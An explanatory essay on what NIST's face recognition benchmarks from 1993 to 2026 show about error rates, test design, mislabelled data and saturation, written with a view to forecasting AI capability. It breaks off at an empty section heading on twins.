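# What a decade of government face recognition benchmarks teaches about forecasting AI capability

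## What the government face recognition tests measure

Face recognition software compares photographs to decide whether two faces belong to the same person. Phones use it to unlock, border agencies use it to check travellers against their documents, and police use it to try to identify people in photographs. Much of the public evidence about its accuracy comes from tests run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency of the US Department of Commerce that works on measurement and standards. The test series goes back to 1993, and NIST now runs it continuously as the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), called the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) until 2023.

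The tests cover two tasks. In verification, or 1:1 comparison, the software decides whether two photographs show the same person, as when a traveller presents a passport. In identification, or 1:N search, it searches a gallery of N enrolled people for the person in a photograph.

### From photograph to decision

Patrick Grother, a NIST scientist who has worked on the tests since 2002, describes how the software works in *Face Recognition* (2026). The software first detects the face in the picture and aligns it to a standard position. A feature extractor, now a deep neural network, then converts the aligned face into a list of numbers called a template or an embedding. A comparator takes two templates and returns a similarity score. If the score reaches a set threshold, the system declares a match. The system's owner sets the threshold as a matter of policy, deciding how many wrong acceptances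 to tolerate to spare legitimate users a rejection.

The scores have no common scale. Some developers use a range from 0 to 1, others 0 to 100 or 300 to 10,000, and NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) warns against reading any of them as the probability of a match. Grother illustrates this with two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2025 algorithm from Paravision gave them a score of 0.4118, which was a strong match because fewer than one in two million pairs of different people score that high on that algorithm. A 2014 algorithm from NEC gave the same pair a higher score, 0.562, but this was a failed match because about one in 500 pairs of different people would score at least that high. A score can be interpreted only after someone has run the algorithm on many pairs of known identity and counted the mistakes.

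### Misses and false matches

Verification has two error rates. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of same-person comparisons that the system wrongly rejects because they score below the threshold. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of different-person comparisons that it wrongly accepts because they score at or above the threshold. NIST estimates the FMR by pairing people of the same sex and of similar age and ethnicity, because random pairs would include many that are very easy to tell apart.

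Older reports use different terms for nearly the same measures: "false reject rate" for misses, "false accept rate" for false matches, and "verification rate" for the share of same-person comparisons that succeed. In the international standard, the accept and reject terms now apply only to transactions in which a person may try several times.

An invented example shows how the two rates depend on the threshold. Suppose a system gives ten same-person pairs scores of 95, 91, 88, 84, 79, 74, 68, 61, 52 and 38, and ten different-person pairs scores of 66, 55, 47, 41, 36, 30, 25, 19, 12 and 7.

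| Threshold | Same-person scores rejected | FNMR | Different-person scores accepted | FMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | none | 0% | 66, 55, 47, 41, 36 | 50% |
| 50 | 38 | 10% | 66, 55 | 20% |
| 60 | 52, 38 | 20% | 66 | 10% |
| 70 | 68, 61, 52, 38 | 40% | none | 0% |

No threshold eliminates both kinds of error, because the two sets of scores overlap. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A better algorithm reduces the overlap, so both error rates can fall at the same time.

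Plotting each row of the table as a point, with the false match rate along the bottom and the false non-match rate up the side, traces the error trade-off curve. A lower curve means a more accurate algorithm. NIST usually uses logarithmic axes because the false match rates that matter in practice are very small. Apple, for example, puts the rate for Face ID at about one in a million. On an ordinary axis from 0 to 100%, everything below 1% would fall in the first hundredth of the width. A logarithmic axis gives every factor of ten the same space. On the vertical axis, a fall in the false non-match rate from 20% to 10% therefore covers the same distance as a fall from 0.2% to 0.1%.

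Small rates also take a lot of data to measure. With ten different-person pairs, the lowest rate above zero that a test can show is 10%. The smaller experiments in *FRVT 2006 and ICE 2006 Large-Scale Experimental Results* (Phillips, Scruggs and colleagues, 2009) had about 750,000 different-person comparisons, which would yield only about seven false accepts at a false accept rate of one in 100,000. The researchers judged that too few to rank algorithms by, so they reported misses at a false accept rate of one in 1,000 instead. The default in today's 1:1 test is one in a million, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

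### Why FRVT 2002 has two miss rates

A miss rate means little without its operating point, which is the false match rate at which it was measured. For example, two miss rates are quoted for the best systems in FRVT 2002, about 10% and about 20%. Both are correct because they were measured at different operating points.

The first comes from the headline result. NIST announced in March 2003 that the best systems verified 90% of people at a 1% false accept rate. The second turns up in a later news story, Live Science's *Feds*, in which the best algorithms of 2002 failed "20 percent of the time", with no false accept rate attached. The missing condition is in the results that Phillips, Grother and colleagues (2003), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002*, published for the three leading systems. Subtracting their verification rates from 100% gives the misses:

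| False accept rate | Cognitec | Identix | Eyematic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18% | 18% | 21% |
| 1% | 10% | 10% | 13% |
| 10% | 4% | 4% | 6% |

So the 10% is the miss rate at a false accept rate of 1%, and the 20% is a rounded figure for the miss rate at 0.1%. Washington Technology's *NIST rates recognition systems* (2003) reported both sets of numbers with their conditions. The 2009 paper supports the same reading, because the organisers' target for the next round was a tenfold improvement on 2002, which they stated as 2% misses at 0.1% false accepts.

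The ambiguity could seriously distort a trend line. In its 2003 announcement, NIST also gave the verification rate from FRVT 2000, which was 80%, or 20% misses, at 1% false accepts. Misses at the same false accept rate had halved by 2002, but anyone who compared the 20% from 2000 with Live Science's 20% for 2002 would conclude that the technology had not improved.

Miss rates depend on the photographs as well as the operating point. Phillips and colleagues held the false accept rate at 1% and found that the best verification rate dropped from 95% on indoor photographs to 54% on outdoor ones from the same day. A miss rate is therefore useful only if it is reported with both the operating point and a description of the photographs.

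### Searching a gallery

In a 1:N search, the software compares a new photograph, the probe, with everyone in the gallery. The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of searches for enrolled people that fail to return the right person at or above the threshold. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for unenrolled people that return somebody.

Search is harder than verification because each probe gets N chances to produce a false match. If the comparisons were independent, the relation would be

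FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N.

With a million people in the gallery and a false match rate of one in a million, about 63% of searches for people who are not in it would return a false match. Keeping that share to one in 1,000 with 12 million people enrolled would require a false match rate of about one in 12 billion. The formula is only a guide, because real comparisons are not independent (relatives look alike, for example) and some algorithms adjust their scores to the gallery. The effect of gallery size was already measurable in 2002. The best system ranked the right person first in 85% of searches among 800 people and in 73% among 37,437, and its success rate fell by two to three percentage points each time the gallery doubled.

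What counts as a miss depends on how an agency uses the search. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) distinguishes investigation from identification. In an investigation, police have a photograph from a crime scene and time to look through candidates. They set the threshold to zero, the software returns, say, the 50 most similar people in order, and a human reviewer compares the faces. NIST scores this use by rank, checking whether the right person came first or at least appeared in the list. The search returns a full list even when the person in the photograph is not in the gallery, so only the reviewer can prevent a false identification. Grother and colleagues caution that human review is also prone to error.

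In identification the threshold is above zero, and the system either acts on its own result or returns nothing. Grother calls this "lights out". NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) examines one example in detail, boarding an aircraft by face with no boarding pass. Some uses fall in between. A driving licence office that checks tens of thousands of applicants a day for duplicate identities sets the threshold so that its staff receive only the strongest matches, and no more than they can handle.

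The same software can look nearly perfect in one mode and mediocre in the other. Grother and colleagues used a Microsoft algorithm to search a gallery of 12 million people. It failed to rank the right person first in 0.45% of searches. When they required a false positive rate of no more than one in 1,000, it missed the right person in 15.8% of searches, about 35 times as many. In most of those extra misses, the right person was still at the top of the list, but the score was too low to distinguish from a stranger's. Poor photographs, ageing and lookalikes account for most of the weak scores.

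### How the programme works

The series began with the Face Recognition Technology programme (FERET), which paid for research on algorithms and held evaluations in 1994, 1995 and 1996. In the full evaluation report on the 2002 Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT 2002), Phillips and colleagues credit FERET with taking the field from its infancy to working prototypes. By 2000 there were commercial products to test, which is why the tests held in 2000, 2002 and 2006 have "vendor" in their name. Further rounds followed in 2010 and 2013. The September 1996 evaluation used 3,813 images and about 14.5 million comparisons, while the main part of FRVT 2002 used 121,589 images and about 15 billion comparisons.

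In 2017 NIST began testing face recognition algorithms as they arrived instead of in periodic rounds. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2017) presented the 1:1 results in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 1* as a draft that they would keep updating, and in August of that year alone they added new entries twice, on the 7th and the 22nd. Testing stopped for about a month in 2025 while NIST updated its computers, as Biometric Update's *Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions as paused NIST biometric tests* reported.

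NIST used the name FRVT from 1999 to 2023, according to NIST slides posted by ICAO (2023), the UN's civil aviation agency. It then split the programme into FRTE, which covers recognition, and a sister evaluation for image analysis, such as estimating age or judging photo quality. NIST tells developers on its *Face Technology Evaluations* page that the procedures for taking part did not change.

Developers submit their software as a black box. In 2002 companies had eleven days to complete each test under government supervision at a naval base in Virginia. From 2006 they gave NIST executable programs, which it ran on its own servers without an internet connection. Today they send a compiled library that works with an interface NIST specifies. NIST can measure the software's accuracy, speed and template size, but does not see how it works. This protects trade secrets and probably helps to attract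 entrants. It also means that the test results don't include the inputs behind each gain, such as training data or computing power.

Entry is voluntary, free and open to developers from any country, and NIST publishes the results under the developers' names. The entries are prototypes from company laboratories, which may differ from what those companies sell. Grother and colleagues tested 127 algorithms in 2018 but noted that some companies claiming to do face recognition had not taken part, and neither had most university groups.

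The photographs are hidden too, and most come from government operations rather than from volunteers. FRVT 2002 used the State Department's archive of Mexican visa applicants. The main set in 2018 consisted of 26.6 million mugshots and similar portraits of 12.3 million people. Visa-type photographs are high quality because an attendant takes them with a dedicated camera, while border-crossing pictures more often have tilted heads, bad cropping and bad exposure. Other categories include pictures from border kiosks and mugshots of the same person taken at least 12 years apart. NIST has also run searches with profile views, webcam shots and "wild" images from photojournalists and amateurs.

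Phillips and colleagues said the images were kept secret in 2002 to put all entrants on an equal footing and to test recognition in general rather than a developer's skill at tuning software to one data set. Secrecy only partly prevents such tuning. NIST forbids software to adapt to the test images and supplies no training data, but its guidance for developers points out that the properties of visa photographs are widely known and that a sample of mugshots is public. Developers also learn their scores and can submit new versions, so although they cannot memorise the test, they can steadily improve their results on mugshots and visa portraits, perhaps while getting worse on other pictures.

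NIST issues no certificates and sets no pass mark. Its reports include a disclaimer that naming a product does not imply endorsement, and Phillips and colleagues wrote that FRVT 2002 was not a "buyer's guide". Buyers have to decide what error rate they can tolerate, and at which threshold. The benchmarks are technology tests, which run software on stored images rather than testing whole systems with volunteers or systems in use.

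Anyone who forecasts AI capability by extending a trend in benchmark scores has to assume that the scores rose because the software improved, rather than because its developers had seen the questions. That assumption is much safer for these tests than for a public one, because the photographs are hidden from developers. Each result also has a developer's name and a date, so a forecaster can follow a single company over time or separate the leaders from the rest of the field. The gap between them was large in 2002, when the two best systems verified 90% of people at a 1% false accept rate and five others verified between 34% and 65%. The series is also long enough that a forecaster can fit a trend to the early results and check it against those of the following decades, which few records of machine performance allow.

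## How error rates fell from 1993 to 2026

An early trend line for face recognition comes from *FRVT 2006 and ICE 2006 Large-Scale Results* (Phillips, Scruggs and colleagues, 2007), which plotted how often leading algorithms missed a true match in 1993, 1997, 2002 and 2006, all at a false accept rate of one in 1,000. The miss rate was 79% in 1993, 54% in 1997 and 20% in 2002, according to *Industry faces up to NIST challenge for better biometrics* (Jackson, 2007), and it was 1% in 2006. The researchers described this as an improvement of two orders of magnitude.

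The line joins results from three different sets of photographs, and the photographs also change between some later results. The table lists the main results for the leading software at each date. Rows with the same letter are close enough in task, photographs and operating point to compare directly. A dash marks a row that can't be compared directly with any other.

| Software from | Task | Photographs | Operating point | Misses | Series |
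|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 1:1 | FERET, different days | FMR 0.1% | 79% | A |
| 1997 | 1:1 | FERET, different days | FMR 0.1% | 54% | A |
| 2000 | 1:1 | FRVT 2000 | FMR 1% | 20% | B |
| 2002 | 1:1 | Visa | FMR 1% | 10% | B |
| 2002 | 1:1 | Visa | FMR 0.1% | 20% | C |
| 2006 | 1:1 | Visa | FMR 0.1% | 2.6% | C |
| 2010 | 1:1 | Visa | FMR 0.1% | 0.3% | C |
| 2006 | 1:1 | High-resolution, controlled light | FMR 0.1% | 1% | – |
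| 2010 | Search of 1.6 million | Older mugshot set | Rank one | 8% | – |
| October 2013 | Search of 1.6 million | Older mugshot set | Rank one | 4.1% | D |
| June 2018 | Search of 1.6 million | Older mugshot set | Rank one | 0.23% | D |
| October 2013 | Search of 1.6 million | Older mugshot set | FPIR 0.1% | 9.7% | E |
| June 2018 | Search of 1.6 million | Older mugshot set | FPIR 0.1% | 1.6% | E |
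| June 2018 | Search of 12 million | Newer mugshot set | Rank one | 0.45% (0.27% corrected) | F |
| Late 2018 | Search of 12 million | Newer mugshot set | Rank one | 0.31% (0.13% corrected) | F |
| Early 2025 | Search of 12 million | Mugshots | Not stated | 0.07% | – |

Series B is the weakest of these groupings. It depends on NIST's description of the 2000 and 2002 tests as comparable.

### Verification from 1993 to 2010

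For the 1993 figure, Phillips and colleagues used a result obtained under the rules of the September 1996 FERET evaluation, not a test held in 1993. The software was a later version of the eigenface method, which describes each face as a weighted mixture of standard patterns, and it could not locate the eyes by itself. The 1997 entry, from the University of Southern California, was fully automatic, yet it had about a third fewer misses on the same photographs.

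In 2002 NIST switched to visa photographs, so the drop from 54% to 20% reflects both better software and different pictures, in unknown proportions. The 1% result in 2006 also came from different pictures, taken with a six-megapixel camera under controlled lighting. They had about 400 pixels between the eyes, compared with about 75 in the visa photographs. Viisage, one of the entrants, also reached 1%, but with three-dimensional scans of the face. Phillips and colleagues attributed the improvement to better sensors and better handling of lighting as well as better algorithms.

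NIST also ran the newer software on the visa photographs from 2002, which makes the comparison fairer because the pictures are the same. Grother, Quinn and Phillips (2011), in *Multiple-Biometric Evaluation (MBE) 2010*, reported miss rates of 20% in 2002, 2.6% in 2006 and 0.3% in 2010, all at a false match rate of 0.1%. Misses therefore fell about eightfold between 2002 and 2006, not twentyfold, and about another ninefold by 2010. This is the best evidence of progress from the programme's first two decades, and it shows that error rates were already falling fast before the industry moved to deep neural networks.

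Visa photographs are easy to match, however, and NIST had limited this set to adults with at least three photographs on file, which skewed it towards young men. In a handbook chapter on evaluation methods, Phillips, Grother and Micheals put the improvement over twenty years at three orders of magnitude, but only for frontal pictures taken in studio-like conditions. Even with that limit, their estimate is too high if the starting point is the 79% error rate from 1993, since a fall from 79% to 0.3% is a factor of about 260.

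In the 2006 tests, three algorithms matched faces across different lighting at least as well as human observers did, at every false alarm rate that Phillips and colleagues measured. This was weak evidence of how the software would perform on a police database, which NIST tested four years later.

### Mugshot searches from 2010 to 2018

The mugshots in the 2010 test came from records that police agencies had sent to the FBI. Head position, lighting and expression varied much more than in the visa photographs, and about 14% of the images were low-resolution webcam pictures that did not meet the standards for mugshots. The best software ranked the right person first in about 92% of searches among 1.6 million people and missed the other 8%. In the same year, the best software missed 0.3% in verification on visa photographs. Because the two tests used different photographs and tasks, joining their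 results into one curve would make accuracy appear to fall sharply.

NIST also changed how it tested searches. It had previously simulated them by running many separate 1:1 comparisons. From 2010 it let the software search an enrolled database by its own method, as it would in actual use, so the mugshot results aren't directly comparable with the 2002 search results either.

NIST (2018) reported that the best software failed in 5% of searches in 2010, 4% in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018.

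The 5% is hard to reconcile with the original 2010 evaluation, in which 8% of searches missed at rank one and 3% missed when an examiner looked through the top 50 candidates. Grother and colleagues wrote in 2018 that NEC, the leader in 2013, had cut its misses by about 30% since 2010, while other active developers had cut theirs by around 10%. If NEC also led in 2010, its 4.1% implies a third starting figure of about 6%. The 2010 and 2014 tests drew on the same pool of images, so the discrepancy may come from how NIST chose the searches or enrolled people with several photographs. The starting figure affects any fitted trend, because misses fell by about a fifth before the big drop if it was 5%, and by about half if it was 8%.

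The drop from 4% to 0.2% is much better established, because Grother and colleagues rebuilt the data set from the 2014 report and repeated the test exactly. Developers submitted the earlier software in October 2013 and the later software in June 2018, so the interval was a little longer than the gap between the publication dates. The share of searches that failed to rank the right person first fell from 4.1% to 0.23%, or about eighteenfold. The share that failed to place the right person anywhere in the top 20 fell by a similar factor, from 2.9% to 0.15%.

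At a false positive rate of one in 1,000, the best miss rate fell only sixfold, from 9.7% to 1.6%. Progress over the same years therefore looks three times as large for an investigator reviewing candidates as for a system that acts on its own results.

### What changed after 2013

Grother and colleagues attribute the jump to deep convolutional neural networks replacing older methods. These networks learn from examples which features of an image to measure. Developers show a network many photographs of each person, with different poses and lighting, and adjust it until pictures of the same person produce similar templates and pictures of different people do not. Early research used many photographs of about 10,000 people, and later training sets included photographs of around 10 million.

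Researchers had been using convolutional networks to read handwriting since the late 1980s, but the networks were new to commercial face recognition, where Patrick Grother's statement in NIST's announcement that they "didn't exist five years ago" is true. The newer networks had deeper designs and were trained on far more photographs, and the whole industry adopted them quickly. All of the top performers in 2018 used them, and at least 28 developers beat the best algorithm from 2013.

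This explanation depends partly on developers' own accounts, since NIST said in its 2019 update that it had learned the cause of the gains from discussions with them. The breadth and timing of the improvement make the explanation convincing, but without the training data, outsiders cannot tell how much of the gain came from better network designs and how much from more data. A forecaster would need to know that to judge whether another jump is coming.

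The networks made the software much more tolerant of bad pictures. The set of frontal mugshots included a few profile views by mistake, and Microsoft's algorithms very often recognised them anyway. By late 2018 some algorithms could match a profile view to a gallery of frontal photographs about as accurately as the best software of 2010 had matched one frontal view to another. NIST called this a long-sought milestone, since profile and frontal views show quite different parts of the face.

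Old and poor-quality images still produced similarity scores too low to distinguish from a stranger's. Grother and colleagues estimated in 2018 that this affected at least 10% of images, and revised the estimate to at least 5% in the 2019 update.

To test ageing, NIST enrolled the earliest photograph of each of 3.1 million adults and searched with 10.3 million later ones, taken up to 18 years afterwards. These are the rank-one misses for four of the eleven algorithms that it listed, all of them from the more accurate group:

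| Algorithm (2018) | After 2 years | After 10 years | After 18 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft-4 | 0.32% | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| ISystems-2 | 1.01% | 2.3% | 4.0% |
| Megvii-0 | 0.94% | 4.7% | 11.1% |
| RankOne-2 | 2.12% | 7.1% | 15.4% |

Microsoft's algorithm missed fewer people with 18-year-old photographs than Rank One's did with two-year-old ones. But accuracy on recent photographs did not perfectly predict accuracy on old ones. Megvii's algorithm was slightly better than ISystems's on recent photographs and nearly three times worse on the oldest.

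### The spread between developers

A buyer can learn little about a particular product from a curve of best results. In 2006, when the best miss rate was down to 1%, some of the 13 groups that entered had results no better than those of 2002, as Jonathon Phillips, who directed the test, told Live Science. In 2010 the worst search software made about ten times as many errors as the best. By 2018 error rates in a single test scenario ranged from a few tenths of a percent to more than 50%, and Grother and colleagues wrote that the least competitive algorithms should not be deployed.

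Neural networks helped the leading developers first and, for a while, widened their lead over the others. Template sizes in NIST's 2019 update still ranged from under 100 bytes to more than four kilobytes, which NIST took as a sign that developers had not settled on one approach.

Error rates also differ widely between algorithms from the same company. NIST (2020) found that NEC's NEC-0 algorithm missed twenty times as many people as its NEC-2. NEC-0 prepared templates much faster, so the comparison partly reflects a choice of speed over accuracy. Still, a customer who knew only that NEC had led a NIST test could have ended up with either algorithm.

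The curve of best results is also distorted because it follows whichever company is ahead. NEC led the mugshot test in 2013, Microsoft ranked first in June 2018, and NEC was first again by the end of that year. Following one developer over time avoids this problem. In a talk in June 2026, Grother plotted the false non-match rates of submissions from a single company, Rank One Computing of Denver, from 2017 to 2026, at a false match rate of one in a million. He described the gains as broad and durable. The chart has no printed values, but the company's rankings give some idea of how much it improved. In the 2018 ageing test, it had the most misses of the eleven listed algorithms on photographs taken two years apart. In March 2026, its new 1:1 algorithm was in the top ten in several categories, according to Biometric Update.

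Grother concluded from the chart that agencies should write regular upgrades into their contracts, because software bought a few years ago may be far behind its maker's current version. The installed systems that people encounter therefore lag behind the benchmark scores, and NIST's tests don't measure by how much.

### New photographs and corrected labels

When NIST moved to a larger set of mugshots in 2018, it ran the same software on the old set and the new one. Forecasters can therefore connect the two series, which they can't do for the FERET result of 1997 and the visa result of 2002. At most thresholds, the software missed about twice as many matches on the new photographs as on the old ones. Directly comparing a 2013 result on the old set with a 2018 result on the new one would therefore understate the progress.

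Gallery size causes less trouble than one might expect, at least at rank one. Grother and colleagues found that misses grow roughly as a power law,

FNIR ≈ a × N^b,

where N is the number of people enrolled and b is small. For Microsoft's algorithm b was 0.17. Going from 640,000 people to 12 million multiplies the gallery by almost 19, and 19^0.17 is about 1.65. The measured misses rose by about that much, from 0.27% to 0.45%. The choice of algorithm made a far bigger difference.

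Errors in the data are a more serious problem, and they matter more as the software improves. When NIST examined the remaining misses, it found some real failures, such as those on faces that had aged or were bruised or bandaged. It also found misses that could not fairly count against any algorithm, because the photograph was a profile view, showed something other than a face, or had the wrong identity attached through a clerical mistake.

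Removing the known cases lowered the miss rate of Microsoft's June 2018 algorithm from 0.45% to 0.27%, and that of NEC's late 2018 algorithm from 0.31% to 0.13%. The correction removed 0.18 percentage points from each rate, which was 40% of Microsoft's misses and almost 60% of NEC's. Progress over those few months also looks faster after the correction, with the best miss rate falling by about half instead of about a third.

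Cleaning the data also removed most of the advantage NIST had found in storing all of a person's past photographs instead of only the latest. Before the correction, NEC's miss rate was 0.14% with all the photographs and 0.31% with only the latest. Afterward, the rates were 0.12% and 0.13%. Much of the advantage had come from cases where the latest image was useless but an older one produced a match. NIST (2021) then removed more images that did not belong in the test, including tattoos of faces and photographs hanging on the wall behind the subject. Misses fell for every algorithm, and searches against only the latest photograph now did better than searches against the full history.

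The older mugshot set had a different flaw. A few people appeared in it under more than one identity, so software that correctly recognised them was marked as making a false positive. These matches scored very high because they were real, and keeping the false positive rate down to one in 1,000 meant raising the threshold above many of them, which caused the software to miss other genuine matches. Grother and colleagues suspected this was why the old set was harder at the strictest thresholds, though easier at most others. The sixfold gain between 2013 and 2018 at a strict threshold therefore probably understates the improvement.

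### Results since 2018

In February 2023, the lowest miss rate for a gallery of 12 million mugshots was Idemia's 0.12%, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark* reported that NEC had lowered it to 0.07% by early 2025. The later article doesn't give a false positive rate for that figure, so it is unclear how much accuracy has improved since 2018. If the 0.07% counts misses at rank one, it is about half of NEC's corrected 2018 result, which would be slow progress over six years. If it counts misses at a strict threshold, misses have fallen more than a hundredfold from the 10.7% that a leading algorithm from SIAT, another entrant, scored in June 2018 at a false positive rate of one in 1,000. Neither comparison should be used in a trend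 line until someone checks it against NIST's own tables.

In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had taken first place in all of NIST's mugshot searches, including the one with the largest gallery. A ranking doesn't show the size of the lead, and the margins seem to be shrinking. *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) reported narrower gaps between developers that month. *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality* (Singal, 2026) reported that TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American company, rose high on the search leaderboard in September, soon after its first 1:1 entry.

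In 1:1 tests, a mid-ranked algorithm in 2026 made fewer errors than the best software of 2002, even under a much stricter condition. NIST's March 2026 update covered more than 350 algorithms, and the one ranked 112th on border photographs missed 1.08% of same-person pairs at a false match rate of one in a million. In 2002 the best software missed 10% at a false match rate of one in 100, which is ten thousand times more lenient, and on visa photographs that were generally better posed. These two results show clear improvement, but no one can calculate an exact rate from them.

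The narrowing among search algorithms is harder to interpret. NIST announced in 2019 that developers would have to show high accuracy in the 1:1 test before entering the search test. Singal (2026) reported in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* that NIST set a new minimum for entrants in October 2026. The 2018 range, which included error rates above 50%, came from a test without an accuracy requirement for entry. Some of the convergence since then is probably real, given how well mid-table algorithms now do in verification, but some of it may reflect the absence of developers who no longer qualify.

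## Why scores stopped improving on some tests

By April 2025, leading developers had almost stopped improving on mugshots in NIST's 1:1 test, although they were still cutting errors on harder photographs. *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition* (Klare, 2025) showed this by using NIST's public leaderboard to compare the ten best algorithms less than three years old with the ten best older ones.

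| Photographs | Older algorithms' error rate divided by newer ones' |
|---|---|
| Mugshots | about 1 ("largely unchanged") |
| Border kiosk | about 1.3 |
| Visa against border | about 1.5 |
| Faces turned 45 degrees or more | over 3 |

Klare called the decline in error rates exponential from 2017 to 2022 and linear since 2023. An exponential decline cuts the error rate by the same percentage each year, while a linear one cuts it by the same number of percentage points. He was describing a slowdown, although a decline that stayed linear would eventually bring errors to zero. Two years of results are too few to distinguish a straight line from a curve that is levelling off.

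Brendan Klare works for ROC (formerly Rank One Computing), which competes in the test. ROC (2025) advertised itself as the top American vendor. Klare also argued that dozens of suppliers now offer top-tier accuracy, so agencies can give more weight to cost and customer support. That view suits any supplier near the top of the rankings, but his figures come from NIST's public results, which anyone can check.

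The choice of older algorithms is a bigger concern. According to Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026), a page by another developer, NIST's results table of March 2023 covered only the two latest submissions from each vendor. If the 2025 table followed the same rule, it would have dropped many old algorithms from active developers, and the older group would have come disproportionately from companies that had stopped submitting. That would exaggerate the gains and make the mugshot result more striking, because the newer group would have had an advantage and still barely did better.

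### Three meanings of saturation

A test is saturated when it no longer shows differences or gains, which can happen for three reasons. The software may have reached the limit of what it can do, for example because the photographs don't contain enough information to tell two people apart. The software may still be improving, but the test has too few hard cases left to measure the gains. Or the remaining "errors" may be faults in the test's labels, so the software is marked wrong when it is right.

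A forecaster should draw a different conclusion in each case. If the capability has reached its limit, accuracy in use will probably stall too. If the test has run out of hard cases, users with difficult photographs can still expect better results. If the labels are wrong, the scores can't show whether the software is improving.

Some evidence helps separate these explanations. If a test has run out of hard cases, the same software should keep improving on harder photographs or at stricter thresholds. If labels are wrong, unrelated algorithms should fail on the same pairs, and a person inspecting those pairs should find the mistakes. If the limit is real, it should persist across generations of software even after someone has checked the labels.

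The large drop in errors on turned faces in Klare's comparison is evidence against a general limit, but it doesn't establish why mugshot scores stopped improving. He suggested identical twins, lookalikes, poor photographs and wrong labels as possible causes, and asked how often the ten best algorithms failed on the same comparisons. If they all do, he wrote, "are they wrong, or are us humans wrong?"

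### How wrong labels hide progress

Suppose that 0.2% of the pairs labelled "same person" actually show two different people. A perfect system rejects all of them, correctly, and the tester records a miss rate of 0.2%. If e is the share of wrong labels and m is the share of genuine pairs that the software misses, then

reported miss rate = e + (1 − e) × m,

which is close to e + m when both are small. An algorithm that misses 0.2% of genuine pairs therefore scores 0.4%, and a successor that makes half as many real errors scores 0.3%. Real errors have halved, but the reported rate has fallen by only a quarter.

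The effect grows as the software improves. This table continues the example, with 0.2% of labels wrong throughout and real errors halving at each step:

| Real miss rate | Reported miss rate | Apparent improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | 1.8% | – |
| 0.8% | 1.0% | 44% |
| 0.4% | 0.6% | 40% |
| 0.2% | 0.4% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 25% |
| 0.05% | 0.25% | 17% |

A steady exponential improvement would look like a slowdown, with the reported rate flattening out just above 0.2%.

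The lowest miss rates on mugshots in NIST's 1:1 test have stayed close to 0.2%. The invented example has a similar figure by coincidence. In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022) listed five leading algorithms from four developers. All five missed 0.21% or 0.22% of mugshot pairs at a false match rate of one in 10,000. Neurotechnology gives the best result as 0.21% in March 2023 and 0.20% in October 2026, both at a false match rate of one in 100,000.

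Making the threshold ten times stricter rejected almost no additional genuine matches, though it would normally reject some. Most of the remaining misses must therefore have scores far below both thresholds. Pairs of different people filed under one name would score that low.

Time between photographs makes little difference to the miss rate either. On mugshots taken at least 12 years apart, the best miss rate in October 2026 was 0.19%, no higher than on the full set. If most of the remaining misses were failures to recognise faces that had changed, they should be more common after 12 years.

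Search results also suggest that the software can do better than 0.2% on mugshots. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification* reports that the best algorithm of March 2023 failed to rank the right person first in 0.10% of searches among 12 million people. NIST had already removed many wrongly included images from its search data. The comparison is rough because the two tests sample photographs differently, but search is the harder task and its miss rate was half as high.

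Either bad labels or photographs with no usable face in them would explain all these results. Somebody has to look at the pairs to find out which it is. Klare proposed that NIST publish a qualitative analysis of the remaining errors and share it with developers.

He also asked what NIST should do with photographs so poor that every leading algorithm fails on them. NIST could remove them, or it could credit developers for flagging them as unusable, which is often the best a system in use can do. But flagging has become harder to get right. Singal (2026), in *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores*, reported that in tests by NIST, the US Department of Homeland Security and the UN refugee agency, a poor quality score did not always predict a failed match. A system that rejected every low-scoring photograph would discard some it could have matched.

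### The wall in mugshot searches

In 1:N searches, scores have stopped improving mainly at strict thresholds. Grother (2025), in *NIST's Face Recognition + Analysis Evaluations*, reported that miss rates in mugshot searches had improved since 2018 but that the error trade-off curve "hits a wall". Past a certain point, any further cut in false positives causes a steep rise in misses.

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, measured how misses increased as a stricter threshold reduced false positives in searches of a gallery of 12 million people. For the two best algorithms, from SenseTime and NEC, the miss rate stayed fairly level until false positives fell to about one in 400 searches, then rose rapidly. At one false positive in 1,000 searches, these two algorithms missed between 3% and 5% of enrolled people, and all the others missed more than 8%.

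The curve turns upward because some pairs of photographs recorded as showing different people score as high as genuine matches. Grother and colleagues attributed this to lookalikes, siblings, twins and people enrolled under more than one identity, and in some cases to one photograph filed under two identities. In April 2025, Grother still put a question mark after twins and proposed redrawing the curve with gallery and search photographs taken on different dates. By June 2026, he listed identity label errors, twins and siblings as the causes.

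A rough calculation shows how few such cases it takes. NIST ran 331,201 searches for people who were supposedly not in the gallery. A false positive rate of one in 1,000 allows 331 of those searches to return someone. About 0.7% of Americans are identical twins, according to Grother. If twins are arrested as often as anyone else, about 2,300 of the people searched for would be identical twins. If only one in seven of them had a twin in the gallery, and the software matched the two, those matches would use up the allowance. Anyone enrolled twice would add to the total.

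Scores therefore stopped improving for two reasons. Some of the remaining errors are labelling faults, as in the older mugshot set, because the same person was enrolled under two identities. Others are real mistakes by the software, such as matching a woman to her twin sister. Nobody has published the proportions, so it is unclear how much cleaner labels would improve scores.

An agency that wants to act on face recognition results without human review can't get the very low false positive rates it would need. Grother and colleagues noted that searches with all ten fingerprints don't have this problem.

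### Twins

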